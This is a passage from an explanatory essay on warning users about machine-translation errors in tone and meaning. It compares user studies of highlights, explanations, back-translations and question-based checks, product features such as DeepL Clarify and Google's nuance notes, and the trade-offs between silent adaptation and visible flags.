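- **Explanation:** a short assessment of the translation by a language model
- **Back-translation:** the Spanish put back into English
- **Question table:** questions about the message, answered once from the original and once from the back-translation

In the table below, over-reliance means changing a right decision to a wrong one after seeing the feedback, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong decision.

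| Feedback | Right final decisions | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Explanation | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
| Question table | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

Every kind of feedback except highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The question table helped significantly more than highlights or explanations, but not significantly more than back-translation. Since half the translations were safe to share, guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time. Even with the best kind of feedback, people were wrong almost a quarter of the time, and in most groups they were worse at spotting bad translations than at accepting good ones.

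Explanations misled people most often, but participants found them as helpful as the question table, rating them 4.39 out of 5. A confident explanation is easy to believe, and someone who can't read Spanish has little to check it against. The problem with highlights was that they marked words participants couldn't read.

Highlights also can't show a change in tone caused by a missing word, such as a dropped "perhaps", because the app can only colour words that appear in the translation. The quality model compares the original with the translation, marks suspect stretches of the translation and grades their severity, and the app then colours those stretches.

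The researchers had made the errors by altering good translations. One kind of alteration, which they classed as minor, changed the intensity of a word, for example from "small" to "very small". That is reasonable for public-health advice, but the same kind of change in an apology, such as from "sorry" to "terribly sorry", could matter a great deal.

### Checking a translation with questions

The question table came from a system that the same researchers describe separately. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, build it up as follows:

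1. A language model lists the separate facts in the original sentence, and a second program discards any that contradict it.
2. A language model writes questions that the sentence answers.
3. The model answers them using the original.
4. Google Translate puts the translation back into the original language, and the model answers the same questions using that version.
5. The system compares the two sets of answers. A mismatch suggests an error.

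In a simulation with no human participants, AskQE correctly accepted or rejected professionally annotated medical translations 75.8 per cent of the time. The other automatic measures were correct between 59.6 and 68.9 per cent of the time.

AskQE does not detect changes of intensity well, as Ki and colleagues acknowledge. Its questions are better suited to checking facts. Almost half of those it generated on COVID-19 texts were about quantities or definitions, and fewer than 1 per cent were requests for an opinion.

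Questions could test social meaning instead. For the office email about the late report, the answer to "Who or what caused the delay?" would be "an out-of-date dashboard" based on the English and "the dashboard, and my failure to check" based on the Japanese. In a clinic, "Has the speaker agreed?" and "How sure is the speaker?" would be useful. Such questions would work only if the back-translation still contained the clues needed to answer them, and there seems to be no published test of them.

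### When people obey the highlights

In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) gave 45 people 16 short passages of French speech with machine translations into English. Participants could send any sentence to a "professional" for retranslation, but the experiment penalized unnecessary caution. A separate program then tried to answer a question about the passage using the resulting English.

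Participants could earn up to 12 points for each passage, and every sentence they sent for retranslation reduced the reward. They lost 6 points if they missed the sentence with the critical error. A third of the participants got no help, a third saw a transcript of the French, and a third saw highlighted errors.

| Help | Questions answered correctly | Average final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 |
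| French transcript | 68.0% | 49.8 |
| Highlighted errors | 70.0% | 38.5 |

People with highlights got the most answers right but the lowest score, because they often sent whatever the software had marked to a professional. This would be the best strategy if professionals had unlimited time. In a hospital with one interpreter on call, it would use up her time on sentences that needed no correction.

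The highlights were also better than a live system could offer, because the error detector had a correct English version of the speech to work from. The errors were again factual. With 15 people in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern fits what Ki and colleagues found for explanations, which is that some people stop judging for themselves when software points out a problem.

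### What a back-translation hides

Some translation products show back-translations, although Han and colleagues write that generic translation apps don't offer quality feedback. Their claim may be true of highlights. Mirai Translate's *What is reverse translation* describes a back-translation feature for text. The speech app VoiceTra, from the Japanese research institute NICT, displays a back-translation under every translation. NICT's manual, *Multilingual Speech Translation Application*, tells users that if the back-translation has the same meaning as their original, "the translation results are considered accurate."

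For facts, this is a fair rule of thumb. For tone, it can fail even when the software makes no further mistakes. Suppose a manager writes to a German client she has never met:

1. She types, "Could you send me the contract?"
2. The software produces *Könntest du mir den Vertrag schicken?*, with the familiar *du*.
3. The back-translation reads, "Could you send me the contract?"

The back-translation looks perfect because English uses "you" for both formal and informal address. The client may still wonder why a stranger is addressing him so informally.

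Indirectness can disappear in the same way. "We will consider it" becomes *kentō shimasu*, which is translated back as "We will consider it". An English writer who means to consider the proposal sees her own words and can't tell that the reader may take the Japanese as a polite refusal. A fluent system can also correct the tone when translating back, for instance by turning a brusque Japanese order into polite English.

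Two writers may interpret the same English back-translation differently. If it calls a proposal "quite good", one may be reassured and the other worried. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) studied how British and American speakers interpret words like "quite" and "very", and traced the differences partly to what the words literally mean to each group.

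Back-translation is better at exposing additions. The added phrase "my failure to check properly" would probably come back in similar words, and the employee could ask where it came from. But back-translation can also raise false alarms about polite phrases. A standard opening in Japanese business email, *itsumo osewa ni natte orimasu*, can come back as a statement that the writer is indebted to the reader, and an American who deletes it because it sounds grovelling makes the email ruder.

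### Alternatives with explanations

A tool can avoid some of these problems by describing the translation's tone instead of translating the text back. For example, the note "This version uses the familiar form of 'you'" gives the manager the information that the back-translation left out.

Google Translate now has a similar feature, which Sheets (2026) announced in February 2026 in *Get more context and understand translations more deeply*. The rollout started with the mobile app in the United States and India. The user enters a phrase and gets several translations, with tips on when to use each. An "understand" button gives an overview of the nuances, and an "ask" button lets the user ask follow-up questions. According to PhoneArena, the notes can explain how politeness levels affect the translation, and users can request a more formal or casual version.

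This is probably the most useful current feature for somebody who already suspects a problem, but the manager who typed one line about a contract has no particular reason to press "understand". There also appears to be no published trial showing that people choose better with these notes. Such a trial would be useful because Ki and colleagues found that people relied too much on written explanations.

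OpenAI's ChatGPT Translate prioritizes style. eWeek's *OpenAI Quietly Rolls Out ChatGPT Translate to Take on Google* lists preset options that rewrite a translation as business formal, academic or child-friendly. As with the "culture-aware" switch that Tenzer and colleagues proposed, the sender agrees to a style without approving each change.

### Asking the sender first

A system can also ask the sender about unclear passages before translating. The German company DeepL announced a feature called Clarify in March 2025, according to The Star's *DeepL announces interactive translation feature to 'clarify' context* (2025). Clarify asks the user what ambiguous passages mean and adjusts the translation to the answer. According to DeepL's *Clarify*, the feature works between English and German and asks about gender, idioms, numbers, dates and specialised terms. The list doesn't include politeness,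 although DeepL has a separate setting for formal and informal tone.

If a tool asked too many questions, people would go back to the plain translate button. *PragAlign* (Zhong and Hachisuka, 2026) describes a system that drafts replies to messages and limits its questions. The system labels each relevant detail, such as the relationship or the urgency, as observed, inferred or unknown. It then asks at most one question, and only if the answer could change the reply.

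Nine native Chinese speakers ranked PragAlign's replies against those of two simpler versions in ten scenarios. They ranked PragAlign first 51 per cent of the time, and its average rank was significantly better than that of either simpler version. Three Japanese speakers ranked replies in Japanese versions of the same scenarios and showed no significant preference.

This study tested social appropriateness, which makes it more relevant than most, but it involved drafting, not translation. When PragAlign asked a question, the answer gave it information that the simplest version never received, which may explain some of its advantage. The raters saw only finished replies, so the study can't show whether people would put up with being asked questions.

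A translation system could resolve much of the ambiguity in a message by asking the writer one good question. If a Japanese supplier types *kentō shimasu*, the system could ask, "Should the reader expect a decision?" and offer "yes", "no" and "leave it open". Without the last option, the supplier would have to give up vagueness that may be deliberate.

### Silent and visible changes in family chats

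Kang, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Designing Transparent AI-Mediated Language Support for Intergenerational Family Communication*, come closest to comparing silent and open adaptation. They recruited 16 pairs of Korean relatives, mostly a parent and a teenager, to chat by text from separate rooms. A GPT-4-based system rephrased expressions, including teenage slang, for the other generation.

Every pair tried three versions. One left messages unchanged, one showed only the rephrased message, and one showed the original and the rephrased message together. Participants rated each version from 1 to 5.

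| | No rephrasing | Rephrased only | Original and rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation quality | 3.00 | 2.62 | 3.53 |
| Closeness as a family | 3.28 | 2.59 | 3.62 |
| Closeness between generations | 2.69 | 3.22 | 3.84 |
| Usability | 3.00 | 2.59 | 3.97 |

The version with both messages scored significantly higher than the silent one on all four measures. With only the rephrased message, people couldn't tell whether an odd phrase came from their relative or the software. Some older participants found that overly formal wording made family members sound unlike themselves, and some participants felt the AI was "speaking for them".

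The silent version's one success was making the generations feel significantly closer than they did with no rephrasing.

The study is small, and each rating came from a single question. A bigger problem with applying it to translation is that a Korean mother can read her son's original message, even if she doesn't know all the slang. An American who can't read Japanese could forward a Japanese original to a bilingual colleague, but he could check little of it himself. Kang and colleagues also tested only visibility, and no participant saw a warning that the tone might have changed.

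### How false alarms add up

None of the products described here advertises a feature that automatically warns users when a translation has changed the politeness or force of a message.

Suppose a meeting has 40 utterances, and the translation seriously changes the tone of 2. A detector catches 80 per cent of real shifts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other utterances. On average, it will flag 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 real shifts and 38 × 0.1 = 3.8 harmless utterances. That makes 5.4 flags, about 30 per cent of them correct.

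Each of the other rows below changes one number.

| | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.6 | 3.8 | 30% |
| Detector catches every real shift | 2.0 | 3.8 | 34% |
| Detector wrongly flags 2%, not 10% | 1.6 | 0.8 | 68% |
| 20 of the 40 utterances have real shifts | 16.0 | 2.0 | 89% |

Cutting the rate of false flags greatly increases the share of flags that are right, while catching every real shift hardly changes it, because there are 38 harmless utterances and only 2 real shifts. In practice, making the detector stricter about what it flags will also make it miss some real shifts. If it missed one of the two shifts but wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of the harmless utterances, 57 per cent of its flags would be right.

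The last row shows a limitation of the experiments. Half the translations that Ki and colleagues used were bad, as were 13 of the 28 that Mehandru and colleagues showed to doctors. Researchers need plenty of errors to measure anything with a few dozen people, but a high error rate makes a mediocre detector look excellent and teaches participants that a warning usually deserves attention. Errors are rarer in ordinary use. Mehandru and colleagues cite a 2019 finding that Google Translate made potentially harmful errors in 2 per cent of Spanish and 8 per cent of Chinese sentences in discharge instructions.

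The starting figures may be too optimistic, because AI judges and people often disagree about tone. Whether 30 per cent is good enough depends on the setting. If each flag takes 20 seconds to check, 5.4 flags take just under two minutes. That delay is easy to accept when a patient is consenting to surgery, but it would irritate two colleagues arranging lunch.

### The case for silent adaptation

The obvious advantage is fluency, since the reader gets a natural-sounding message with no notes to interrupt it. Much of the adaptation is also unavoidable. German, for example, requires a choice between *du* and *Sie*, and readers don't want a notice about every pronoun. Good human translators routinely make such choices without footnotes.

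This is convincing for the grammar that a language requires, but less so when the software adds things. *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2025), a study of politeness in translation, warned its human raters that some translations would "contain new or modified information" to match the original's politeness. A human translator who adds an apology can explain it when the client asks, and a client who dislikes the answer can hire someone else.

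Silent adaptation also avoids embarrassment. An employee may not enjoy learning that her email would have sounded rude, and her supervisor doesn't need to know. But this is mainly a reason not to tell the supervisor. The employee can handle a private note, and it might help her write a better email next time.

A system that silently rewrites messages gives no false warnings, but it still has to detect which messages need changing. If the detector in the example rewrote everything it flagged, it would alter 3.8 harmless utterances per meeting, and nobody would be able to dismiss these changes as they could a mistaken warning.

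### The case for flags

The message goes out in the sender's name, so the sender should get to approve what it communicates, including any added confession like the one in the office email.

A sceptic could object that people click through warnings without reading them, and that in the experiments they often decided badly even when they did read them. Both objections have some merit, especially against vague warnings such as "the tone may differ", which leave the sender to guess what is wrong. An employee can more easily answer "The Japanese says that you failed to check the dashboard. Keep this?" because they know whether it is true.

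Flags could also let companies shift responsibility onto users. A vendor that puts "check important translations" under every result can later say that it warned everyone. It would be unfair to treat this warning as evidence of the sender's consent, since she can't check a language she doesn't know. A specific notice with a record of the sender's answer is much better evidence of who decided what.

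The strongest practical argument for flagging doubtful translations is that it can give people a chance to correct a mistake before it does harm, though in a live conversation the warning may come after the other person has taken offence.

### Who should see the flag

For written messages, the sender is usually the best person to ask about a doubtful translation, because she knows what she meant and asking her privately reveals nothing to anyone else.

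Warnings are harder to give in live meetings. Steele (2026), in *Google Meet expands real-time translation across 63 languages*, reports that each participant can turn on speech translation in their preferred language, so a speaker with five listeners may be heard through five translations. Warning the speaker about problems in all of them would make it impossible to talk, so any warning would probably have to go to the listener concerned.

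A note to the recipient can reveal what the sender chose to leave unsaid, as with *kentō shimasu* or the 2001 letter to China. The note "The original wording is noncommittal" reveals less than "This is probably a refusal" because it describes the wording without guessing at the speaker's motives.

Telling both people at once sounds like the fairest solution, and human interpreters do it when they announce an intervention. *CC-Mediation* (2026) tests whether language models can do something similar by interjecting in a conversation between people from different cultures with one to four sentences addressed to both. In one of its measures, an AI judge rates how well the model's remark carries out a prescribed type of mediation. A high rating wouldn't show that the two people understood each other better or welcomed the interruption.

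The balance of power between the two people also matters. If an asylum official sees "tone uncertain" beside an applicant's answer, the official may doubt the applicant instead of the software. The notice should make clear that the uncertainty lies in the translation, and the applicant should be able to see the notice too.

A listener may also need to know about changes that the speaker chose. *Google Translate could soon get its own version of Gboard's Rambler* (Schenck, 2026) reports an unreleased "Smart assist" option in the app's code that would apparently clean up speech before translating it, as an alternative to a literal mode. Google may never release it. Rambler, the existing Gboard feature, removes filler words and backtracking, which would be welcome when ordering dinner. But a doctor who hears "It started on Monday" would want to know that the patient had said, "Monday, no, maybe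 Sunday."

DeepL, by contrast, now aims to keep hesitation and urgency audible in its voice translation, with the speaker's vocal characteristics preserved in 14 languages at first, according to Technologist's *DeepL übersetzt jetzt auch Stimme, Tonfall und Emotionen* (2026). If that works, the doctor could hear some of the patient's doubt without a flag. But a hesitant voice can't restore a "maybe" that the translation left out, and a misplaced synthetic pause could make a confident patient sound unsure.
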